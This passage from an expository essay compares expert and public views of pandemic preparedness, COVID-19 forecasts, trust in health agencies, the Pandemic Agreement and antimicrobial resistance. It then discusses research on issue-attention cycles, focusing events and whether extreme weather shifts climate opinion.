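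Federal grants that help American states and cities prepare for health emergencies also fell, from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, a cut of about half after inflation. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government distributed about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles, from the national stockpile. It never replaced most of them.

Voters gave politicians little reason to spend more on preparedness. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Pandemics may differ from floods and storms, but the incentive is probably similar. Voters can fear disease without asking candidates to prepare for it. The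 gap between experts and the public on pandemics was therefore mainly one of priority and action. Experts wanted far more preparation than governments paid for, while the public's concern was moderate and rose with each outbreak.

### The preparedness index and early reassurance

Experts also made serious mistakes. In October 2019 three organizations, including the Johns Hopkins center behind Event 201, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on readiness for epidemics. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. On February 26, 2020, President Donald Trump held up a chart of the rankings at a press conference to show that the country was ready.

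The two countries ranked highest in the Global Health Security Index went on to have some of the highest death rates in the rich world. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* studied wealthy countries and reached the conclusion in its title. A wider comparison, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the index nor a separate set of official evaluations was associated with faster detection of COVID-19 or fewer deaths. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that the index did not include Taiwan, which did very well in the first months.

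The failure was less complete than it looked in 2020. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with COVID-19 death rates in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union at several dates. Early on, countries rated better prepared had more deaths per person ($r$ = 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths ($r$ = −0.55). The virus reached rich, well-connected countries early, and those countries also counted their dead more completely. By mid-2021 they had vaccines. But with so few countries, one or two can change the correlation a lot, and these results do not justify the ranking of the United States.

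The index mostly measured whether a country had things like laboratories and written plans, and could not measure whether leaders would use them. It ranked the United States 175th for access to health care, but this weakness did not show in the country's overall score. In 2022 Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found that infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and each other more, while preparedness scores predicted little.

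Some scientists and officials also reassured the public in the first weeks. On January 21, the day the United States confirmed its first case, Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, said the virus was not something Americans should worry about "right now". In late February the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Five weeks later the CDC advised everyone to cover their faces.

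Fauci had said that the situation could change, and a shortage of working tests kept officials from knowing how far the virus had spread. The experts were also not unanimous. On February 25 Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned Americans that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and the next day Trump told them that the risk was very low. The public does not seem to have stayed reassured for long. Pew interviewed people between March 3 and 12, before the national emergency, and 73 percent called infectious disease a major threat.

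### What experts and lay people predicted

The best direct comparison of the two groups comes from Britain. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey of 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of them questioned between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians and mathematical modelers, with fewer clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions about the end of the year and, for each, gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the right answer. The last two columns of the table show how often the ranges contained it.

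| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that were right | Public's ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

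To compare errors of different sizes, the researchers treated a guess of a third of the right answer as equally bad as a guess of three times it. For a prediction $\hat{x}$ and an outcome $x$, the error is

$$e^{\left|\ln(\hat{x}/x)\right|}$$

A typical expert was wrong about British deaths by a factor of 2.5, and a typical member of the public by a factor of 3.8. For infections, the factors were 3.2 for experts and 25.5 for the public.

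Members of the public thought the virus was about four times as deadly to an infected Briton as the experts did, but they expected one-sixteenth as many infections. The first difference fits the usual pattern, in which the public is more alarmed than experts, and the second reverses it. Underestimating the spread was the more dangerous mistake, because a person who expects only 250,000 infections in a country of 67 million has little reason to stay at home. Britain's hospitals had already recorded about 10,000 deaths by the end of the main survey week, so the public's median estimate of deaths implied that the epidemic was half over. People may have been repeating a figure they had heard from the government's chief scientific adviser, who had said in March that keeping deaths below 20,000 would be a good outcome.

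Both groups were overconfident. A well-calibrated person would have got three of the four ranges right on average, but the experts got 1.8 and the public 0.5. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter of a numeracy test got 0.7, so difficulty with numbers explains only part of the difference. The experts also did better after adjustment for age and sex, which earlier comparisons of experts and lay people had usually omitted.

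The experts were volunteers found through social media, not the scientists who advised ministers. They may also have known published estimates of the fatality rate, which would have helped with two of the questions. But infectious disease modelers also did badly. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of modelers in the United States. On March 16 and 17, 2020, 18 of them predicted how many cases the country would have reported by March 29. Recchia and colleagues report that the total was 139,061, more than 15 of the 18 had thought plausible. The modelers' central estimate for American deaths in 2020 was 195,000, about half the eventual total.

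*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey from March 2020, found that health workers underestimated the scale and length of the pandemic, though by less than other people did. The experts in Britain showed the same pattern.

Epidemiologists sometimes overestimate the severity of an epidemic. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, only 37 percent of published predictions came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" scenarios were too high. Epidemics grow exponentially, so a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast within weeks. People's response to the forecast also changes the growth rate. The next expert forecast will therefore probably give too narrow a range, but COVID-19 is not a reason to assume that it will be too low.

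### Concern, priority and trust since 2020

In March 2020, according to Poushter and Fagan, Democrats and Republicans differed by 57 points in their concern about climate change but were equally concerned about infectious disease, as they had largely been in 2014 and 2016. By July, however, 85 percent of Democrats but only 46 percent of Republicans told Pew that COVID-19 was a major threat to the population's health.

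The public as a whole then came to see the coronavirus as less of a priority. In January 2021, 78 percent of Americans told Pew that dealing with it should be a top priority for the president and Congress. A year later 60 percent did, and in January 2023 only 26 percent. The drop was a reasonable response to COVID-19, which vaccines and past infections had made much less deadly. It was still a poor time to forget about the next virus, but the poll question didn't distinguish between the two. Concern about infectious disease in general fell less. In Pew's international surveys, the typical share of people who call it a major threat was 69 percent in 2020 and has since been around 60 percent, although the countries surveyed have changed.

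Americans' trust in the health agencies that would issue the next pandemic warning has fallen sharply. In a Harvard poll of 2,205 adults in the spring of 2026, 50 percent trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77 percent a year earlier (Brownstein, 2026, *Poll*). Trust also fell to 66 percent for state health departments and 70 percent for local ones.

The timing suggests that the pandemic itself was not the main cause of this fall in trust. *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026) notes that the same poll had put trust between 74 and 78 percent from 2022 to 2025. The drop came after the second Trump administration appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, to run the health department. Republicans were the exception, as their trust rose slightly from 63 to 67 percent, moving from well below the national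 average to well above it.

The pollsters asked about the CDC just after two questions about the Trump administration, which may have made the answers more partisan. But KFF (2026), a health research organization, also found trust in the CDC at its lowest since the pandemic, after the administration reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. Many Americans who distrust the CDC still trust doctors' associations, so they have not necessarily stopped listening to experts, but in an emergency they would hear competing advice.

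### Money and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments spent trillions of dollars on COVID-19 and then far less on preparing for the next pandemic, much as the World Bank's group would have predicted. In September 2021, when COVID-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day, the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and other defenses. Congress never approved the plan. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to help poorer countries, had raised roughly $2 billion by 2024.

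American spending has since been cut further. The administration dissolved USAID, the agency that ran most foreign aid, and Nix (2026) argued in *Is the US Prepared for the Next Pandemic?* that the administration's policies had weakened the country's defenses. In a June 2026 poll of 1,321 adults, KFF (2026) found that 40 percent thought the government was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, while 34 percent thought it was more prepared. Since January 2025, the share of Democrats who said "less prepared" had risen from 27 to 67 percent, and the share of Republicans who said "more prepared" had risen from 44 to 56 percent. Democrats may have been reacting to real cuts, but those cuts cannot explain why Republicans became more confident. Many people were probably judging the president rather than how prepared the country was.

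On May 20, 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not take part. The agreement is not yet in force because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes in return for a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their output available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. During COVID-19, poorer countries shared data but were among the last to get vaccines.

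Negotiators disagree about how firmly to link the two halves. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at talks in September 2026 wanted standard contracts that would bind drug companies. The European Union opposes such contracts and has criticized the approach as "transactional". African countries want samples and data to stay under national or regional control, and want companies to sign a contract before seeing them. One objection is that a company may be able to get a sequence elsewhere and so have little reason to sign. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

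In May 2026 the countries missed their deadline, and WHO (2026) announced that they would ask for up to another year. In *WHO*, an account from an advocacy group that supports developing countries, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes delegates still working in September on what "pathogen with pandemic potential" means. On November 13, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

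None of these governments says the danger is small. A few weeks before the November talks, their leaders adopted a declaration at the United Nations calling for the annex to be finished. The governments disagree about who should pay and who should get the vaccines, and more alarm would not settle that. The question of who should pay was easier to settle for ozone, where the costs were small.

### Bird flu and the next pandemic

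Many specialists still watch H5N1 more closely than any other virus. In 2024 it appeared in American dairy cattle. By the end of 2025, health officials had confirmed about 70 human infections in the United States, mostly among farm workers, and two deaths, but no spread from person to person. The CDC rated the current risk to the general public as low.

Experts worry about how that could change. Influenza viruses carry their genes in eight separate pieces. If a bird flu virus and a seasonal one infect the same cell, the new viruses can contain pieces of both, in any of

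$$2^8 - 2 = 254$$

new combinations. Most would probably be harmless or unable to spread, but the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 began with mixtures of this kind. With the virus spreading on farms again as the flu season began, Gray (2026), in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*, reported health experts' warnings about exactly this. Eighteen months earlier, the US government had canceled awards worth more than $700 million to the drug company Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines.

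The public seems uncertain about outbreaks rather than indifferent to them. By July 2026 an Ebola epidemic centered in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 750 people, making it the third largest on record. When KFF asked whether the US government was doing enough to keep Ebola out of the country, 38 percent said no, 23 percent said yes and 39 percent were not sure.

In a March 2023 poll for PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network (2023), two groups that campaign for preparedness, 61 percent of Americans agreed that the world had entered an era of increasing risk from deadly outbreaks. The poll's statement named four diseases and said that such threats could "land at our doorstep in a matter of days". This wording probably increased agreement.

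Some experts have put a number on the danger. In 2021 researchers at the Center for Global Development and the risk-modeling company Metabiota estimated that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2.5 to 3.3 percent chance of starting in any year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is between

$$1 - 0.975^{25} \approx 47\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.967^{25} \approx 57\%$$

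The estimate relies on a short record of past outbreaks and a good deal of modeling, so the real uncertainty is wider than that range. The American polls did not ask for a probability, so someone who calls disease a major threat could have in mind a much higher or lower chance than the estimate.

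## Antimicrobial resistance: decades of warnings and little public attention

Antimicrobial resistance kills more than a million people a year, and doctors have been warning about it for about as long as they have had penicillin. It has still received little public attention. People pay attention to a pandemic once it starts, but resistance had no first case to notice, and death certificates seldom mention it.

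### How antibiotics select for resistance

Antibiotics mostly do not create resistant bacteria. They kill the others. Any large population of bacteria is likely to include a few mutants that can break a drug down or pump it out. Let $q$ be the resistant share and $s$ the fraction of ordinary bacteria that survive a course of treatment. If all the resistant ones survive, their share afterwards, $q'$, satisfies

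$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{s}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant and the drug kills all but one in 100,000 of the rest. After one course, about one survivor in 11 is resistant. After a second, resistant bacteria outnumber the others 10,000 to one. The immune system usually kills the survivors, so the patient recovers. But the drug also reaches harmless bacteria in the gut, which can pass resistance genes to more dangerous species, so even a correct prescription adds a little to the problem.

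The resulting harm is spread across many diseases. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, the most thorough study so far, covers 22 kinds of bacteria and 11 types of infection, from pneumonia to bone infections. The deadliest combination of bacterium and drug, methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), accounted for only 130,000 of the 1.14 million deaths the researchers attributed to resistance in 2021.

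Many victims were also ill with something else. If chemotherapy weakens a patient's defenses and a resistant infection kills them, the death usually counts as a cancer death. The researchers therefore searched deaths recorded under other causes for signs of sepsis, which is organ failure brought on by the body's response to an infection. Records detailed enough for this came from only 23 countries, and the team had to model the rest.

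### Warnings from 1945 to 2024

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, ended his Nobel lecture in December 1945 with a warning about resistance. He imagined a Mr. X who treats his own sore throat with too little penicillin and breeds resistant streptococci, which then kill his wife. The streptococci that cause sore throats are still susceptible to penicillin, but another species was already becoming resistant. At a London hospital, Mary Barber found that the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* samples resistant to penicillin rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948. *Antimicrobial Resistance and Its Drivers* reports that doctors also found resistance to streptomycin in some tuberculosis patients within a year of the drug's approval.

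For a few decades, companies found new drugs about as fast as bacteria overcame the old ones, which made the warnings easy to ignore. By the 1990s few new classes of antibiotic were appearing. In March 2013 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, called resistance a "catastrophic threat" and asked ministers to put it on the national register of emergencies, alongside terrorism. She also wrote a popular book, but her campaign influenced governments more than readers. In 2014 Prime Minister David Cameron asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review the problem, and O'Neill published his final report in 2016.

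The UN General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance in September 2016 and its second in September 2024. At the second, governments agreed to try to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 percent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. Negotiators dropped a proposed target to cut antimicrobial use in farming by 30 percent.

### Ten million deaths a year?

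O'Neill's review produced the best-known number in the field, a forecast that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. The usual estimate at the time was 700,000. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, agreed that the problem was large and growing but thought the forecast too unreliable to help. In simplified form, the model behind it, by the consultancy KPMG, multiplies four numbers:

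$$\text{deaths} = N \times r \times k \times m$$

Here $N$ is the number of bloodstream infections, $r$ the share that are resistant, $k$ a multiplier to include infections elsewhere in the body, and $m$ the added risk of death.

The consultants took $N$ from European hospitals, mostly large ones that treat the sickest patients, and applied the European average to the rest of the world. The share $r$ is too high wherever doctors send samples to a laboratory only after treatment has failed. If 100 of 1,000 patients have resistant infections and doctors test only 300, including all 100 of those, the apparent share is 33 percent instead of 10. The multiplier $k$ relied on two small studies, which covered 12 relevant bloodstream infections in Brooklyn and four in Spain. The values for $m$ ranged from 0.2 to 30 percent, and nobody had published how they were chosen.

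The projection to 2050 was even weaker. The scenario behind the 10 million figure apparently assumed that resistance would soon rise by 40 percentage points and that infections would double. Where 10 percent of infections were resistant, these two assumptions alone multiply deaths by ten, and de Kraker and colleagues found no data to support either. The total also included malaria and HIV as well as bacterial infections, according to *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing of Antimicrobial Peptides to Better Predict Efficacy*.

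Better estimates came from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project (GRAM), beginning with *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022). Its researchers gave two figures because nobody knows what would happen to these patients in a world without resistance. Attributable deaths are those that would not have occurred if each resistant infection had been treatable with the usual drugs. Associated deaths are those that would not have occurred if the patients had had no infection at all. If $RR$ is how many times deadlier an infection becomes when it is resistant, then

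$$\text{attributable} = \text{associated} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{RR}\right)$$

The first study estimated that 1.27 million deaths in 2019 were attributable to antimicrobial resistance and 4.95 million were associated with it. In 2024 the project revised these estimates slightly and extended them to earlier and later years.

| | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million |
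| 2019 | 1.20 million | 4.94 million |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

The 2021 figures imply that resistance makes an infection about a third deadlier on average, so most people who die with a resistant infection would probably have died even if the infection had been treatable.

O'Neill's model counted only the added risk from resistance, so his 10 million should be compared with the 1.91 million, about a fifth of his number, rather than the 8.22 million. His forecast was probably a large exaggeration, even though the figure of 700,000 for the present was, if anything, too low. *Antimicrobial Resistance and Its Drivers* mistakenly takes the 4.95 million as a sign that the world is closer to 10 million than people had thought, and *Mechanisms of antimicrobial resistance*, a recent review, still repeats the 10 million.

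The GRAM results also don't fit well with the idea of a rapidly growing catastrophe, although a million deaths a year is still a serious problem. Between 1990 and 2019, the spread of resistance among bacteria added about 675,000 associated deaths a year, and a larger and older population added 2.5 million. A fall in the death rate from sepsis removed 3.1 million, so the total barely changed. Deaths fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 percent among people over 70. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* attributes the expected rise in deaths by 2050 largely to population growth and aging, and forecasts a fall in the age-adjusted death rate.

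Laboratory data on the bacteria themselves are more worrying. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) drew on more than 23 million confirmed infections. About one in six of those in 2023 was resistant, and resistance was rising in more than 40 percent of the combinations of microbe and drug that WHO tracks. But *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* points out that 48 percent of countries did not report that year and that about half of those that did lacked reliable systems. De Kraker's point about selective testing applies here too, and such testing may partly explain South-East Asia's reported rate of one in three. Europe has better laboratories, and ECDC's *Urgent action needed to safeguard the effectiveness of antibiotics* (2026) warned in November that resistant bacteria were still spreading there.

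### What people think resistance is

In autumn 2015, WHO (2015) surveyed 9,772 people in 12 mostly poor or middle-income countries. Seventy-six percent wrongly thought resistance happens when a person's body gets used to antibiotics. This mistake matters because it makes resistance seem like a personal problem rather than a shared one. Someone who believes it can reasonably conclude that people who rarely take antibiotics are safe, as 44 percent of respondents did.

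Among the same respondents, about three-quarters of those in China, India and Viet Nam agreed that resistance was one of the biggest problems in the world, though only 27 percent of those in Barbados did. Agreeing with a statement read out by an interviewer is weak evidence of concern, and 64 percent of all respondents also expected medical experts to solve the problem before it became too serious. Respondents were readier to say what others should do. According to AVMA's *Survey* (2016), about 75 percent wanted farmers to use fewer antimicrobials, and as many wanted governments to reward the development of new ones.

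Europeans do not understand resistance much better. Almost half of respondents to the Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission released in November 2022 thought antibiotics worked against viruses, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and ECDC publish data to improve understanding of antimicrobial resistance*. Only 23 percent had taken antibiotics in the past year, the lowest share since the series began in 2009, though pandemic restrictions had also reduced other infections. In France, 41 percent of adults had never heard of antibiotic resistance, according to Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025) in *Antibiotic Resistance*, even though a famous campaign had told people since 2002 that antibiotics are "not automatic".

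The term "antimicrobial resistance" may be partly why the problem gets little public attention. In 2019 the Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, published advice based on testing messages with the public in several countries. It favored the name "drug-resistant infections" and told campaigners to explain how resistance undermines modern medicine and to talk about the present rather than 2050.

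Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions*, tested six names for antimicrobial resistance among 40 health terms, first with 237 Americans and then with 924 Britons. Participants rated how risky each term sounded from 1 to 7, took a vocabulary test, and then tried to pick the terms they had seen out of a longer list. The British results follow.

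| Term | Average risk rating | Share who remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant infections | 5.88 | 82% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5.69 | 91% |
| Superbugs | 5.60 | 88% |
| Bacterial resistance | 5.14 | 89% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 4.93 | 83% |
| AMR | 4.13 | 81% |

"Cancer" scored 6.65. "AMR", the abbreviation specialists use, scored close to the middle of the scale, and its ratings varied much less than those of the other names. Many people probably didn't know what it stood for and chose the midpoint, which doesn't mean they thought it was safe. Krockow and colleagues concluded that "antibiotic resistance" was the best existing name overall, but that the problem needs a new one.

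A later randomized experiment, *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension*, also found that "antibiotic resistance" worked better than "antimicrobial resistance – AMR". People who saw the simpler name were more likely to say they would finish a course of antibiotics. It is unclear whether finishing the course would help. WHO counted stopping early as a mistake in 2015, but trials have since found shorter courses as effective for several common infections, and a longer course gives resistant bacteria more time to spread in the gut. Neither experiment measured how people actually used antibiotics.

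### Why the gap persists

A better name would not change who gains from antibiotics. Suppose a course of treatment benefits a patient by $b$ and adds a total cost of $C$ through resistance, spread evenly over $N$ people. The patient gains from taking it whenever

$$b > \frac{C}{N}$$

Society gains only if $b > C$. With $N$ in the millions, almost any benefit makes an antibiotic worthwhile for the patient, including the reassurance a worried parent gets from a prescription for a child's cold. Doctors face nearly the same choice, because they see the patient in front of them while the harm occurs elsewhere.

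Antimicrobial resistance has also had no event comparable to the ozone hole. In 2016 a woman in Nevada died of an infection that resisted all 26 antibiotics available in the United States, but newspapers covered it for only a few days. Campaigners also have no obvious opponent, as those against CFCs had in DuPont, because the people causing the problem are mostly doctors and patients trying to treat an illness.

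Britain was an exception in the early 2000s, when newspapers blamed MRSA on dirty hospitals. In the 2005 election, the Conservatives asked on a poster how hard it could be to keep a hospital clean. The government had already promised to halve MRSA bloodstream infections in England by 2008, and hospitals did so. People could evidently become alarmed about resistant bacteria when they could picture where the danger was and whom to blame. But their alarm was about hospital hygiene and did not extend to their own use of antibiotics.

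### Policy without much public alarm

Officials can reduce prescribing without frightening patients. In a trial published in 2016, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues studied 1,581 English medical practices that prescribed more antibiotics than most. Half received a letter from Sally Davies saying that 80 percent of practices in their area prescribed fewer. Over six months, the practices that received the letter prescribed 3.3 percent fewer antibiotics than the others, at almost no cost. The researchers also tested leaflets and posters for patients, which had no significant effect.

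The French campaign is the best argument for addressing the public. Winter antibiotic prescriptions fell by about a quarter in its first five years. But the campaign had no comparison group, and it also trained doctors and gave them quick tests for bacterial sore throats.

Farmers once gave animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. The European Union banned the last of these growth promoters in 2006, and the United States ended the use of medically important ones for growth in 2017, after which sales of those drugs for livestock fell by a third in a year. Such bans can reduce resistance. Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, and by 2000 resistance to it in one species of gut bacteria from chickens had fallen from 73 to 6 percent. In pigs, resistance fell only after farmers also used less of a second drug, because the bacteria carried the genes for resisting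 both drugs together. Public opinion did influence farming in Sweden, which acted first, in 1986. Its farmers had asked for a ban because they feared losing consumers' trust.

Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve, so its maker sells very little. Achaogen, an American company, went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after regulators approved its antibiotic. In 2022 England began paying a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much its hospitals used. American senators proposed a similar scheme in 2020, but Congress had not passed it by 2025.

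Public alarm therefore seems unnecessary where professionals control the drugs and the remedy is cheap, but professionals do not control them everywhere. In WHO's 2015 survey, 93 percent of South Africans who had taken antibiotics got their last course from a doctor or nurse, compared with 56 percent of Russians.

Expensive measures have made less progress. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries now have national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 percent of countries have funded and fully carried out theirs. Just 36 percent have a national laboratory equipped to test for the main resistant bacteria and fungi. Voters who have never heard of resistance are unlikely to complain about these gaps. In 2025 the British government, which had commissioned O'Neill's review, ended the Fleming Fund, which paid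 for laboratories in poorer countries and helped pay for the GRAM estimates.

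## When sudden events close the gap, and when they do not

Antimicrobial resistance has killed millions of people without any single event that most of the public remembers. People who campaign about slow hazards often expect that a disaster will eventually force governments to act, as the ozone hole seemed to. Political scientists have studied that expectation since the 1970s, and their evidence only partly supports it.

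### From Downs to Birkland

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans' attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of his essay, which divides the cycle into five stages. At first a problem may alarm experts, but the public barely notices it. Dramatic events then alarm the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage they learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged or bored and others avoid thinking about the problem, and a newer issue usually takes its place. In the last stage attention returns only occasionally, but the agencies and programs that governments created at the peak tend to survive.

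In the first stage of Downs's cycle, experts may already be alarmed about a problem that the public has barely noticed. He expected the full cycle mainly for problems that harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, and that result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few. The problem also had to be dull, or become dull once the dramatic events stopped.

He thought conditions were usually worse before the public took an interest than afterward. That does not fit slow hazards well, because CFCs and carbon dioxide accumulate while nobody is paying attention. Concern does not always fade, either. More Americans worried a great deal about climate change in 2026 than in 1989. The cycle seems to describe attention and priority better than concern.

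*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of the theory by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment it was the 1970s, when 67 percent of the environmental changes took place. In areas with records from both before and after the peak, activity averaged 66 percent higher afterward. A burst of attention can therefore have a lasting effect on government even if the public loses interest. But the average includes defense and international affairs, which peaked in the 1940s, and the Cold War explains later activity in those areas better than lingering public interest does.

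In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why so much attention produces no policy. He built on the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions and decision makers often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anybody wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. Change becomes likely when the three meet in a "policy window", though most windows close unused. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these windows as often fleeting, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that specialists may need to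 prepare a solution in advance, since attention often moves on before anyone can design one.

Advocates therefore keep a solution ready and attach it to whatever problem comes up. In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of urban mass transit promoted it as a remedy first for traffic, then for pollution and the energy crisis. Kingdon also found that crises affect transport policy more than health policy, according to a summary by Mowl for an MIT course. One likely reason is that a plane crash kills many people at once, whereas most patients die separately.

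Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test in 1998. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm must fall mainly on one place or community. The public and officials must also learn of the event at almost the same time, which gives officials and companies little chance to prepare their own version.

Birkland compared how Congress and interest groups responded to different kinds of disaster. An organized profession of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Oil spills set environmental groups against the industry. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that it had failed to agree on for more than a decade. *Agenda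 Setting and the Policy Process*, a later survey of this research, also stresses that focusing events work differently across policy areas.

Climate change cannot be a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because it is not sudden. A flood or a heat wave can be one, but it affects climate policy only if people connect it to climate change.

### Extreme weather and opinion

*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on whether experiencing the weather affects people's views on climate change. Of the 32 papers that asked people what weather they had experienced, 27 found a link. But people already worried about climate change are more likely to say they have experienced its effects, so their views may affect the experiences they report, rather than the other way around. Papers that used weather records had mixed results. The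 largest, with 348,500 Americans surveyed between 1999 and 2017, found a small but robust increase in worry where annual temperatures were higher. The few studies that followed opinion over time found little or no effect.

Gärtner and Schoen (2021) also used repeated surveys of the same people, matching answers from up to 18,010 German voters between 2016 and 2019 with records from 514 weather stations. Unusual or extreme local weather did not make voters more aware of climate change as a political problem.

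In a 2020 paper, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger used election results and the timing of Californian wildfires to estimate how a nearby fire changed support for costly climate-related ballot measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometers of a recent fire, and the effect fell to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometers. It was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in strongly Republican ones. Because people don't choose when a fire will come, this design is much better than asking them what they remember. But because ballots are secret, the results describe neighborhoods, not individual Democrats and Republicans.

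Stanford News (2020) reported a survey that seems to contradict this, suggesting that experience of wildfires may narrow the gap between the parties. The published study, *Baptism by Wildfire* (2021), linked people's answers to their distance from fires and their exposure to smoke. The two results are compatible if they concern different policies. The Stanford team was interested in adaptation, meaning protection against fires and other effects of a changing climate. Republicans whose towns nearly burned down have good reason to want that protection, whatever they think about carbon dioxide.

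The widest comparison is by Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*. They surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries about five climate policies and about how far climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country. They then estimated what share of each country's population had faced seven kinds of event over the past few decades. In simplified form, their model for person $i$ in country $j$ is

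$$\text{support}_{ij} = \beta_1 A_{ij} + \beta_2 E_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $A$ is how strongly the person blames climate change for a type of weather, $E$ is the country's exposure to it, $u$ is everything else about the country, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else about the person. Blaming climate change predicted support for the policies. Exposure did not, for five of the seven kinds of event. People in countries with more wildfires were more supportive and people in countries with more heavy rain were less so, but both links disappeared when the researchers controlled for land area and belief in climate change.

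The effects are small. Cologna and colleagues plot them on a scale marked from −0.1 to 0.1 standard deviations, and a tenth of a standard deviation is only about 0.04 points on their three-point measure of support. The comparison also favors blame over exposure, because the models had about 47,000 individual answers about blame but exposure data for only 65 countries, and nearly everyone in every country had been through a heat wave. The results also don't mean that persuading people to blame climate change would win their support for climate policies. The researchers acknowledge that people who already favor those policies may be readier to blame it.

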